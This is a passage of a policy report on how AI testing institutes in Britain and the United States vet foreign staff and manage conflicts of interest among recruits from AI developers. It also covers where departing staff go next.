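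Joint protection is in fact slightly worse than that of the weaker partner, because a leak from either one is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stronger institute has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year and the weaker one 4%, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 5%

Halving the stronger institute's risk would lower the total only to about 4.5%, while halving the weaker one's would lower it to about 3%. The stronger institute may therefore protect its own secrets better by helping its partner improve its vetting than by tightening its own checks.

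Institutes can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to share. For the first joint exercise of the international network of institutes, in November 2024, British, American and Singaporean testers used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so they could compare methods without trusting each other with a developer's secrets. That approach doesn't work for unreleased models, for which early warning matters most.

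For those models, the partners could agree on a minimum check for everyone involved and give the developer a list of their names. They could also keep jailbreaks and safeguard designs at one institute and send the other only the conclusions. The second institute would then have to take some results on trust, which is reasonable for the most dangerous material.

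## Can foreign nationals work at the institutes, and how are they checked?

The UK institute can hire citizens of almost any country, including for work on joint evaluations, and relies on vetting to decide what foreign recruits may see. Every employee of the US centre must be American. NIST, which hosts the US centre, also has hundreds of foreign guests in its other laboratories, and in early 2026 it tried to limit how long they could stay. The available data don't show that nationality is a good predictor of who will misuse access.

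### Britain's two sets of rules

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its careers page that it can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical posts and sponsor visas, but it doesn't name the exceptions. Applicants for non-technical posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, either through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (the British form of permanent residence), settled status for EU citizens, or a few other routes.

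As a result, an American engineer can move to London to look for jailbreaks, but an American who has just arrived would probably not qualify to write policy briefings, although an Indian or a Nigerian could. This difference makes little sense as a security measure for AI testing, because the engineer is likely to learn far more about the weak points in developers' safeguards. A better explanation is that Britain has many capable policy officials but few engineers who can defeat a frontier model's safeguards.

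Some sensitive civil service posts, mainly in intelligence, defence and diplomacy, are open only to UK nationals. AISI does not mention having any such posts. The residence rules for its clearances keep many newly arrived foreigners out of the most sensitive posts, but they would also hinder a Briton who had spent the past decade abroad.

### How NIST reviews its guests

NIST calls a non-citizen who works with it but is not its employee a "foreign national associate". *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to guest researchers and support contractors, including those who work remotely. The term also covers permanent US residents (green-card holders).

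The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023) puts the number of foreign research associates at about 800 in an average year, compared with about 1,700 American ones.

Since January 2020, a NIST security team has reviewed every foreign associate before they start and once a year afterwards. The associate's sponsor, the NIST employee who will host them, reports their past and present affiliations, their funding and what they will have access to. The sponsor also explains how the two met, because an unexpected approach from a stranger could be an attempt to collect information. The team compares the answers with published papers, export-control lists and an Australian database of Chinese universities with military links.

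The team meets with the sponsor and the sponsor's managers when an applicant comes from a "country of concern", the US government's term for a state whose conduct it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The team usually handles other cases without a meeting.

Officials then run a background check, in which they compare the applicant's fingerprints with FBI criminal records, look for the name in a terrorist screening database and confirm the person's immigration status. Applicants who have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years also go through the investigation for a low-risk federal job. The security team's review covers some things these checks could miss, such as a scholarship from a foreign government.

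### The 2025 risk matrix

In November 2025 NIST added a matrix to its published guidance on these reviews. The reviewer uses it to separately rate the technology, the organisations involved and the individual. The table gives the main indicators.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Basic research with little or no military use | Military use some way off, or significant commercial value | Military use in the nearer term, or a known target of hostile collectors |
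| Organisation | No foreign links of concern | Past links | Current links |
| Individual | No foreign ties of concern | Past work with universities or military bodies in a country of concern | Current work of that kind, or deliberate deception |

The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a news site in Colorado, where NIST has one of its two main campuses.

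The reviewer sets the initial overall rating at the highest rating in any row, rather than adding up points, and then considers other factors. Precautions such as closer monitoring of the person's computer use or narrower access can lower the rating by one level at most. Even a high rating doesn't automatically lead to refusal, because the organisation still has to weigh the risk against the benefit of the work.

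In the individual row, the rating depends on a person's ties rather than their nationality. A Chinese citizen who trained in Singapore and has no links with Chinese institutions could get a low rating, while an American with a current project at a Chinese military university would get a high one. Strouse and colleagues also advise reviewers to treat a former undergraduate differently from a graduate student, who is more likely to have done defence-related research. Nationality still affects the procedure, because associates from countries of concern automatically get the in-person review.

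If the US centre applied the matrix to AI testing, the overall rating would often depend mainly on the technology row. A model that finds exploitable flaws in software has military uses, and NIST lists AI among the technologies that countries of concern target. Anyone helping to test such a model before its release would start with a high overall rating, whatever their nationality. That seems right, because a leaked finding does the same damage whoever leaks it.

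### The three-year limit

In early 2026 NIST went well beyond the matrix when managers began telling staff, apparently only by word of mouth, that non-citizens could stay for no more than three years. James Kushmerick, director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the limit at a staff meeting on 4 February, according to researchers quoted in Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Boulder Reporting Lab first reported the story on 12 February.

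Its sources said that graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from abroad would get two-year agreements, with a possible one-year extension. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve each agreement personally. Before taking on a foreign researcher, a laboratory would have to show that no qualified American was available.

NIST would review existing researchers by country, finishing those from "high risk" countries, such as China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, by 31 March, those from "medium risk" countries by the end of September, and those from close allies by the end of the year. Scientists who spoke to Physics Today understood that the three-year limit included time already served and applied to green-card holders. NIST had also just restricted non-citizens' after-hours access to the laboratories, according to Boulder Reporting Lab.

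On 17 February NIST said the change was a proposed update and not yet final, but sources inside the laboratory told Boulder Reporting Lab that the change was already in force. They said NIST was revising some researchers' agreements and had told others to find a new laboratory. Both accounts could be accurate if managers were acting on a draft. In a letter to Burkhardt that month, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the secrecy had left scientists "in the dark".

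Burkhardt gave researchers their first written account on 6 March. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, he wrote that NIST had no explicit ban on associates from any country and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay. Group leaders told foreign researchers that the March deadline no longer applied. But NIST had not restored the end dates it had brought forward, and Burkhardt said he was still reviewing the security rules.

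No final policy appears to be public. The White House has since become more welcoming to foreign scientists in general. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, reports that the White House promised in its August strategy to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. The previous year's National Security Strategy had said that global talent undercut American workers. Neither document determines how NIST will treat its guests.

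### Do these rules cover the US centre?

The three-year limit would not have affected the centre's own employees, who are all US citizens.

A non-citizen among the centre's guest researchers or nonprofit collaborators would fit the definition of a foreign national associate, even if they worked remotely. NIST's annual review would presumably apply to them, as would any time limit NIST reinstated. NIST does not appear to have confirmed this, and the centre hasn't disclosed whether it has any foreign guests.

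A time limit would be a poor safeguard for AI testing in any case. If an institute replaced a guest researcher every three years, four people would learn its methods in 12 years, compared with two if each stayed for six. Everyone who leaves takes some of that knowledge with them, and those forced out may feel less obliged to protect it. A limit might stop someone from gaining unusually broad knowledge of developers' secrets, but managers could prevent that more easily by moving the person to other work.

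### Fewer questions for Americans

GAO found in 2023 that NIST asked American associates for much less information than foreign ones. Both had to disclose their employer, but only foreign associates had to disclose other positions, current and expected research funding, and any part in a foreign talent recruitment programme, which a foreign government uses to attract scientists. American associates had ordinary background checks but no research security review.

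NIST officials said they concentrated on foreign threats. The auditors replied that Americans can have troubling foreign ties too. They cited a former Harvard professor who worked on federally funded research and lied to the authorities about his role in China's Thousand Talents programme. A court sentenced him in April 2023.

From the 2020 to the 2022 financial year, NIST's foreign reviews covered about 1,900 research associates. NIST turned away two, both for their affiliations with foreign governments, and rated another ten as medium to high risk, all of them Chinese citizens. A further search in a screening system shared by law enforcement and intelligence agencies found nothing of concern about any of the ten. NIST still took precautions in each case, most often by giving security training to the people around the associate.

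Reviewers may have overestimated the risk from those ten people, or the ten may have had ties that the system didn't record. GAO does not give the total number of Chinese associates, so nobody can tell from its figures whether ten was a large share.

The auditors also interviewed 12 sponsors, who are NIST employees. Three were unsure what they had to disclose about their own outside affiliations, and four did not know of the agency's requirements on talent programmes. Twelve people can't represent the whole laboratory, but these gaps matter because NIST relies on sponsors to notice and report suspicious behaviour by their guests.

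NIST agreed to collect more information from American associates and planned to adapt the form it uses for foreign associates. In November 2024, GAO was still waiting for NIST to adopt the new form. The delay matters for the US centre if, as seems likely, most of its outside collaborators are Americans. One of them could have a Chinese research contract that NIST had never asked about.

### What the health research cases can show

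A second audit covers five agencies that fund research at universities and other institutions. NIST isn't one of them, but the audit includes some of the few figures that break down cases of suspected foreign influence by citizenship. These figures come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the only one of the five with usable data.

GAO's *Research Security* (2026) analyses 657 allegations that NIH received between 2017 and 2024. China was the country allegedly responsible in 570 of them (87%). The scientists involved included both US citizens and green-card holders, and green-card holders were significantly more common in the China cases than in the others. But a scientist's citizenship made no statistically significant difference to whether the case ended in resignation or dismissal.

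These counts show that citizens can also be targets of foreign influence. They can't show how risky any nationality is, because GAO does not report how many scientists in each group NIH funded. In an invented example, 60 cases involve green-card holders and 40 involve citizens. If NIH funded 1,000 green-card holders and 4,000 citizens, the rates would be 6% and 1%. If it funded 6,000 green-card holders and 4,000 citizens, both rates would be 1%.

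The data also classify cases by the country of the foreign link, not the scientist's nationality, so an American who hid a grant from a Chinese university counts as a China case. The numbers also depend on where investigators look. Most of the cases began inside NIH, and an agency that looks mainly for links with China will mostly find those. The number of cases peaked in 2019 and then fell, probably more because of changes in scrutiny than changes in scientists' loyalties.

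The cases also don't closely resemble the misuse an AI testing institute has to fear. NIH defined a serious violation as failing to disclose a foreign grant, talent award, patent or financial interest. Some scientists who didn't disclose these may also have passed on secrets, but others may just have filled in a form badly.

Scientists who identified as Asian made up the majority of those accused. If NIH had been opening weak cases against them, a smaller share of their cases should have ended in a serious violation. GAO found no significant difference between races in that share, and it concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in outcomes. This is mild evidence that NIH treated people fairly once it had opened a case, but it doesn't cover scientists of other backgrounds whom NIH never examined.

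Once NIH had a specific allegation, cases involving China were also no more likely than others to end in a finding of a violation.

GAO looked for five safeguards against discrimination:

- written procedures;
- demographic data;
- more than one level of review;
- staff training;
- public commitments from leaders.

All five agencies had some of these, but none had assessed whether they worked. The Department of Energy rejected the advice to assess them, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination. The other agencies are unlikely to produce figures like NIH's, since none plans to collect or use demographic data in these reviews. They cited cost, legal limits and the fear that scientists would distrust the exercise.

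### Relatives abroad and talent programmes

The best reason to consider nationality is that a foreign government may have power over someone a tester loves. Officials could threaten a parent's job or freedom to make the tester hand over a developer's safeguard designs, and an otherwise honest person might give in. The NIH data don't show how often this happens, because a failure to disclose a grant is not evidence of coercion. Coercion is also hard to count because victims have good reason not to report it.

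But the threat depends on where the relatives live. A naturalised American with parents in Tehran is as exposed as an Iranian citizen with parents there, but the American meets the US centre's citizenship rule. An Iranian whose whole family has moved to Toronto is less exposed than either. Vetters therefore learn more about this risk by asking about relatives than by checking citizenship.

Foreign talent programmes are a second concern. Many are ordinary fellowships and exchanges, but others pay scientists to hand over unpublished data or designs. According to GAO, some Chinese programmes may single out ethnically Chinese researchers living in the United States, so background can affect who gets an offer, though this doesn't mean it affects who accepts. The programmes can recruit people of any citizenship, as the Harvard case shows. Since February 2024, federal guidelines have prohibited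 staff of research agencies from joining any foreign talent programme, which should include the US centre's employees.

A foreign national who leaks a secret may also be able to go home, out of reach of the courts. This problem is more specific to nationality, and interviews cannot remove it.

### What exclusion costs

NIST's attempt at a limit shows how quickly such a policy can drive people away. One scientist told Boulder Reporting Lab that more than half of the graduate students and postdocs in their group were foreign, and that all the foreign ones were planning to leave. An outside collaborator told Physics Today that some group leaders were losing eight or more people. A senior scientist said that managers had advised staff to bring in an American, have a foreigner train that person, "and then get rid of the foreigner".

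Most of these sources were anonymous and opposed the policy, so they may have described the worst cases. But Boulder Reporting Lab reported that foreign researchers were still leaving after Burkhardt's email in March because they no longer trusted that they could finish their work. The head of Icarus Quantum, which used NIST's facilities, said the company would leave Colorado as a result.

AI testing would probably suffer at least as much. GAO cites a 2020 Georgetown University study which found that most of the companies on a Forbes list of America's most promising AI start-ups had immigrant founders. An institute that hires only citizens excludes many of the people who understand the technology best.

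The security gain may be small in return. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an institute has 300 staff, of whom 60 are foreign nationals. One in 100 of the foreign nationals will eventually misuse their access, compared with one in 200 of the citizens. The expected number of offenders is:

(60 × 1/100) + (240 × 1/200) = 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8

Foreign nationals are twice as risky as citizens in this example, but two-thirds of the expected offenders are citizens. If the institute replaced every foreign national with a citizen, the expected number of offenders would fall only to 1.5, and the institute would exclude about 200 people for each offender it avoided. If foreign nationals were four times as risky as citizens, it would exclude about 67 people for each offender avoided.

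Some managers might accept that trade-off for a post with access to unfixed weaknesses in several developers' systems. But there is no good evidence that the true ratio is four, or even two. Herbig's study of American spies can't provide that evidence, because it includes no foreign nationals for comparison.

Nationality rules can also break the law or come close to it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires federal research agencies to apply their security policies without targeting people for their race, ethnicity or national origin. A citizenship rule does not automatically target national origin, since Americans have many national origins. Still, a review that starts with Chinese citizens will mainly affect people of Chinese descent, and Boulder Reporting Lab noted it was unclear how NIST's plan fit with anti-discrimination law.

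Unfair treatment can also weaken security. Reviewers rely on people to disclose past affiliations, and Strouse and colleagues advise that a disclosed past tie need not be a concern. A researcher who expects to lose their place over a Chinese scholarship has a strong reason to leave it off the form. Colleagues may also hesitate to report a small worry about a foreign friend if they think managers will overreact.

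### Asking everyone the same questions

The institutes should treat a tester's nationality as a reason to ask further questions, not as grounds for accepting or rejecting them. Both institutes could ask every tester, citizen or not, about foreign funding, outside positions, talent programmes and close relatives whom a hostile government could threaten. NIST's form for foreign associates already includes most of these questions, and NIST could give the same form to American associates, as it agreed to do after the 2023 audit.

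The UK institute has more to add to its checks, because BPSS, the basic check it asks for in some of its safeguards work, does not specifically cover foreign research funding or obligations to a foreign university. The institute may ask about these in interviews. If it doesn't, it could hire a red-team engineer without learning that a foreign government was still paying part of their income. This could happen as easily with a British recruit as with a foreign one.

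The US centre has a good reason to employ only citizens in posts that need a clearance, because non-citizens can't normally get one. The case for requiring citizenship is weaker for unclassified work. The centre could invite a Canadian specialist as a guest and limit them to public models until the review team had examined their ties. If the team found no ties of concern, nationality alone would be a poor reason to make the specialist leave after three years.

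## How are people from AI companies brought in, and how are their conflicts of interest handled?

The institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test, because those companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. A recruit may have shares in a former employer, friends on its staff or a plan to go back. Any of these can create a conflict of interest, a private interest that could influence the recruit's official work even if they try to be fair. The usual remedies work fairly well for people who have left a company for good, but much less well for those who expect to return.

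### Why hire from developers?

Only a few companies train frontier models, and much of what their engineers know never appears in a published paper. Someone who has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests has a good idea of where that training fails. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in a 2024 advertisement for research scientists that its staff included "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at both.

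Jade Leung left a management job at OpenAI in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). From August 2025 she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, which tests OpenAI's models.

That could be proper, but outsiders can't easily check. When announcing her move to vice-chair, neither Markson nor the Cabinet Office mentioned whether she ever held OpenAI shares or stayed out of decisions about the company. She is also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, which is a much smaller concern because Hoover doesn't build models.

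Government pay is far below what developers offer. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised £65,000 to £145,000 for chemical and biological specialists, which is generous for the civil service. A 2024 advertisement offered £85,000 to £135,000, about half of it ordinary salary and half a "technical talent allowance", which the institute adds to compete for specialists. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the ordinary salary, so the pension is less generous than that rate suggests.

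The US centre's recent vacancies offered salaries of up to $197,200. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research jobs in San Francisco at $300,000 or more, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary. An engineer who moved from one of those jobs to the centre could lose a third of their salary and any future share grants.

Low pay may help protect an institute, since people who accept it probably care about the work. But it also favours applicants who can afford a pay cut because they own valuable shares in an AI developer, and those applicants have the most to declare. Others may treat the job as a year or two of public service before they return to a company.

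### Routes into an institute

The table shows the usual terms of each route. Individual agreements can differ.

| Route | Who pays the person | Whose rules bind them | Return to a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The institute | Government employment and ethics rules | Possible, but they have no job waiting |
| Secondment | The home employer, though the host may repay it | The home employer's contract and the host's conduct rules | Yes, if a developer sent them |
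| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution or a grant | The home employer's rules and an agreement with the host | Yes, if a developer employs them |
| Adviser or chair | The government, if the post is paid | A code for public appointments and any personal agreement | They may keep business interests throughout |
| Contractor | Their own firm, from the institute's fee | The contract | They may work for developers at the same time |

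Direct hire creates the fewest conflicts of interest because the person should have only one employer. In 2024 the UK institute required researchers to work at least four days a week for at least a year, and it advertised contracts of 12 to 24 months. A four-day week leaves time for a second job, so managers need to know about any other work a part-time tester does. Because the contracts are short, many recruits must also start thinking about their next employer soon after they arrive.

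A guest researcher at the US centre is not normally a federal employee, so many of the ethics laws that bind employees don't apply. NIST would have to write equivalent obligations into the guest's agreement.

Advisers' conflicts of interest are harder to handle. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's AI adviser, had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. An adviser with that many interests could not step aside from every decision that affected them and still give much advice on AI. The department said that Clifford and Saul Klein, another shareholder in the AI company Faculty with an official role, had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior civil servant. The department released only part of the information in response to a freedom of information request for the declarations, according to DSIT's *Response*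 (2024).

An adviser can learn what the testers found without having a pass to the testing rooms. Leung held both jobs at once, but any prime minister's adviser could reasonably ask for a briefing on a dangerous new model. An institute should therefore check an adviser's interests before briefing them, as it would check a tester's.

Contractors may have several clients, as SecureBio does in the US centre and the EU. A contractor who also tests models for a developer has a commercial reason to keep that developer happy. The institute can ask for a list of clients and specify in the contract which companies' models a particular person may not test.

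Developers' staff can also work closely with an institute without changing jobs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research agreement that promises "shared access to data and ideas", joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. Google DeepMind's researchers stay on its payroll, so nobody needs to approve a secondment. But a tester who has spent a year writing papers with them may find it awkward to criticise their next model.

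### Has a developer lent staff to an institute?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer lending an employee to the UK institute, though it may have happened. In March 2025 an MP asked how many people the institute's parent department had borrowed from the consultancy Hakluyt. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that there had been none since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Clark also said individual business units held the data on secondments, so the department may have had no central list to check. The break-up of that department in July 2026 can only have made old records harder to find.

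In its 2024 advertisement, the institute invited people who failed the civil service nationality rules to apply anyway, because it might be able to second them "from either your current employer or a third party organisation". A foreign engineer could therefore, in principle, have tested models while still on a developer's payroll. The institute has less need for such secondments now that it can hire almost all nationalities for technical posts.

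The documented secondments are to the wider department. openDemocracy (2026) found that three organisations had sent people there: the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy; the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation set up by Oracle's founder; and Faculty, which sells AI software and consultancy. None is a frontier developer, and openDemocracy does not report any of their secondees working in the testing institute.

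The Tony Blair Institute paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to spend 11 months in the department from November 2024. Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he advised on delivering the government's main AI plan. Laura Gilbert, who had led a government AI team, left and then returned for four months on secondment from the Ellison Institute. She said she returned to hand the team over to an interim replacement. She then became head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute.

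Faculty seconded a member of staff for four months from October 2024, and the government declined to say what they did. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Other ministries awarded the contracts, and there is no evidence that the secondee helped Faculty win them.

The government told openDemocracy that "the usual propriety and ethics rules apply for all of our secondees". Those rules can require a secondee to keep secrets and declare interests, but the secondee's home employer still decides their next promotion.

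Industry groups openly describe what employers gain from secondments. techUK's *DSIT opportunities* advertised 25 part-time, 12-month placements in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2025, and promised employers that secondees would return "equipped with new insights, connections, and strategic experience". That is reasonable for a post on semiconductor policy, but at a testing institute the insights could include a rival's safeguard designs, and a part-time secondee would be back at their company's offices the same week.

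Borrowing staff can be expensive too. During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty lent Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, a member of staff for one day a week over two months. Labour valued this at £36,000, or roughly £4,000 a day. openDemocracy described this as pay of about £600 an hour, but the figure more likely reflects what a consultancy charges its clients. At that rate, the UK institute's top advertised salary of £145,000 would pay for about 36 days of work.

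### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration has gone further than Britain in formally borrowing staff from industry. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies at salaries of $135,000 to $195,000. According to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025), companies can lend staff for two years. These staff take leave from their employer but keep their shares, and return when the two years are over.

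The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the US Tech Force, lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Google's public-sector business among the programme's first partners. Four of those five companies, counting Google as one, have testing agreements with the US centre. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, partners can nominate their own employees and commit to considering people from the programme for jobs afterwards. Recruits who need security clearances must get them through the normal process.

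It is unclear whether any Tech Force recruit works at the centre. But the programme's terms still matter, because it gives agencies an existing way to put a developer's engineer on a testing team.

In early 2026 the Justice Department advised that recruits could keep company shares they had not yet fully earned, as Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported. The legal question was whether this would break a separate law that forbids companies from paying people for government work. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked in Nextgov why the government was hiring people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer".

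OPM head Scott Kupor promised safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2026). The advice on outside pay covers only whether recruits may keep their shares. It does not authorize them to work on matters that affect the shares' value.

### Declaration, divestment and recusal

Officials manage conflicts mainly with three tools. Declaration means telling the employer about an interest, such as shares or a spouse's job. Divestment means getting rid of the interest, usually by selling it. Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect it.

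New staff should declare their interests first, because managers can't act on interests they don't know about. The US centre gives new researchers 30 days to file their financial disclosure. In that time, a researcher could test a model made by a company they partly own, so a manager should ask about shares in developers before assigning the first test.

The United States backs recusal with a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. In outline, federal employees commit a crime if they:

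1. take part personally and substantially in a particular official matter, such as a contract or an investigation;
2. know that they have a financial interest in it;
3. do so without a waiver or an exemption, where the matter would directly and predictably affect that interest.

The law also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation that employs the official, and of any company with which the official is negotiating or has arranged a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official broke the law wilfully. Agencies can waive the rule in writing if they consider the interest too small to affect the official's work, and small holdings in listed companies are exempt.

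An evaluation of one company's model probably counts as a particular matter, especially if a bad result could delay the model's release. A centre employee with a large holding in OpenAI should therefore take no part in testing OpenAI's models. Someone on leave from OpenAI should do the same even without shares, because the company still employs them.

Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. Civil servants must follow a code of conduct and declare relevant interests, and a breach usually leads to discipline rather than prosecution. Criminal law still covers bribery and serious abuse of office.

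Recusal protects the integrity of a test better than it protects trade secrets. Suppose OpenAI lends an engineer to the US centre, and the engineer steps aside from all work on OpenAI's models. The remaining work includes testing models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The engineer would spend the secondment learning about the weaknesses of OpenAI's rivals, and might also benefit if they scored badly. Section 208 would apply less clearly here, because a rival's bad result affects OpenAI less directly.

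Some of the companies also own stakes in others, as Google does in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI. A tester who sold Anthropic shares but kept a large holding in Google would still gain a little from Anthropic's success.

The institute therefore needs to keep a secondee from a developer out of more than just the tests of their home company's models. It could limit them to working on public models and building tests that contain no developer's secrets. That would waste some of their experience, but an institute that wants to use all of it can offer them a permanent job.

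### Ian Hogarth's agreement

Ian Hogarth's case is the fullest public example of divestment. Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK institute's predecessor in June 2023. He owned shares in several AI companies and remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the terms he agreed with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant.

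Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the body's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his holdings in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department considered it outside the institute's scope.

Unusually, Hogarth received what the shares had been worth when he became chair in June 2023, regardless of their value on the day of the sale. To use invented numbers, if a holding was worth £50,000 in June 2023 and £150,000 when it was sold, Hogarth would get £50,000 and the other £100,000 would go to the buyer. Even if the sale took months, a favourable test result or a friendlier government policy could no longer make him richer.

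This solves a problem, because shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. Under an ordinary promise to sell, the chair would have had an interest in good news about Anthropic until the deal closed. But DSIT does not name the buyers or give the dates and amounts. If a buyer was a friend or business partner of the chair, that person would have benefited from a rising price. There is no evidence that any buyer was, and DSIT could have settled the question by naming them.

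Hogarth instead arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his shares in Stability AI. The published terms don't explain how, but he might have promised any profit to charity, for example. He could still have wanted a company he had backed to succeed, but he had much less reason to favour it if he couldn't profit.

Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. But the institute's main work is testing, and the published terms do not separately bar the chair from discussions of a company's test results. The sales made this gap less important for Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera.

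Hogarth also agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in those stakes. Small, passive holdings through a collective fund were exempt. He promised not to share non-public information from the institute with his outside interests. That promise is necessary, but outsiders can't easily verify it, and an investor who has seen which safeguards fail is unlikely to forget it when judging a start-up that sells safeguards.

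The department had to decide what was within scope. It cleared several of Hogarth's other investments without publishing a list, as well as those of his wife, who runs a carbon-removal start-up. He was also a director of Oriole Networks, which develops networking equipment for AI data centres. An institute's scope can grow, so someone should have repeated this exercise whenever the institute began a new kind of testing.

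Even with these gaps, the agreement was stronger than a private declaration because the public could see which companies created a conflict and what Hogarth had done about each. Few researchers own as many stakes in AI companies as he did, but an institute could use the same pricing rule for any recruit with hard-to-sell shares in a developer.

### Unvested shares and the way back

Divestment works only for assets a person can sell. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee gains full ownership in stages, commonly over four years. Staff who resign usually lose any unvested shares.

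An engineer at an AI company might be granted 4,000 shares, worth $100 each, vesting evenly over four years. After two years, the engineer owns 2,000 of them. If they then resign to join an institute, they will probably lose the other 2,000, worth $200,000, but they can sell the shares they own and so remove the conflict of interest.

If the engineer joins through the Tech Force instead, they can keep the unvested half of their shares. Bad news about the company's next model could cut its share price by 10%, which would cost them $20,000 on paper. They can't sell these shares because they don't yet own them, so recusal is the only way left to manage the conflict. As a secondee, they also have a job at the company to protect.

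The prospect of being rehired is harder to deal with because there may never be an offer. A tester who hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason to avoid annoying it, and perhaps to seem helpful. Section 208 applies once the tester starts negotiating for a job with the company or has an arrangement for one. It probably doesn't apply to a private hope, or to a partner company's general promise to consider people from the Tech Force.

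This affects direct hires too. Leung gave up her job at OpenAI, but any former employee of a developer could apply to return, and a good reputation there would help. An institute can't ban such hopes, and if it refused everyone who might later work for a developer, it would have almost nobody to hire. But it can ask testers to report any approach from a developer, and move those who are approached off that company's models the same day. It can also have two people judge each important result, only one of whom has worked for the model's developer.

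### Why did Collin Burns lose the director's job?

Collin Burns, who was briefly director of the US centre in April 2026, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to press reports, the White House removed him after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In November, the Associated Press also reported that the director had been hired and then fired within days.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The Daily Signal, which published the article, first wrote that Burns would leave the centre, then changed the wording.

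The two accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. They may describe the same few days, since a new employee can start work before the paperwork is finished. The Commerce Department's version doesn't explain why the department changed its mind about someone it had just chosen.

As director, Burns would have had a conflict of interest in leading the centre's evaluations of Anthropic's models, including Mythos, while the company and the government were openly at odds. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a decision Anthropic was challenging in court. Full recusal would have prevented Burns from discussing one of the most important developers, which is part of the director's job.

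Still, politics explains the decision better. Burns's employment history was no secret, so an official worried about a conflict could have raised it before the appointment. Neither Goldman nor Mitchell mentions shares, a proposed recusal or advice from an ethics lawyer, which a conflict review would normally involve. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, yet the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, the company in dispute with the administration. Officials also complained that nobody had told them of the appointment, which suggests a struggle over who controlled the centre.

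The administration could have asked Burns to sell any Anthropic shares and let a deputy handle the company's evaluations for a year or so. It might also reasonably have decided this was too cumbersome for a director and chosen Fall from the start. Appointing someone from a developer and dropping them within days was worse than either. An engineer considering a large pay cut to join the centre now has to wonder whether a former employer's dispute with the White House could end the job in its first week.

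## Where do institute staff go next, and what rules apply when they leave?

Collin Burns lost the director's job too soon to learn many secrets. Other senior people had served much longer when they left the two institutes, and one of them joined a developer. Britain's rules on officials' next jobs cover the risk that a company could gain from what a recruit knows about its competitors, but departments mostly use the rules to limit lobbying. The main US law barely covers what departing officials know.

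### Public departures

The table gives the best-known departures in rough date order.

| Person | Post | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US centre | Early 2025 | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Director, US centre, for a few days at most | April 2026 | Not known |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK institute | 2026 | A new research nonprofit, while still advising the institute |
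| Chris Fall | Director, US centre | July 2026 | Not known |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, UK institute | August 2026 | Back to GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute | September 2026 | Vice-chair of the institute and part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |

Kelly became Anthropic's head of "beneficial deployments", one of several former Biden officials the company hired, according to Goldman. The US centre signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, while she was director, so she probably knew something about how both companies' models had performed. There is no evidence that she misused that knowledge, and nothing in her new title suggests that she works on safeguards.

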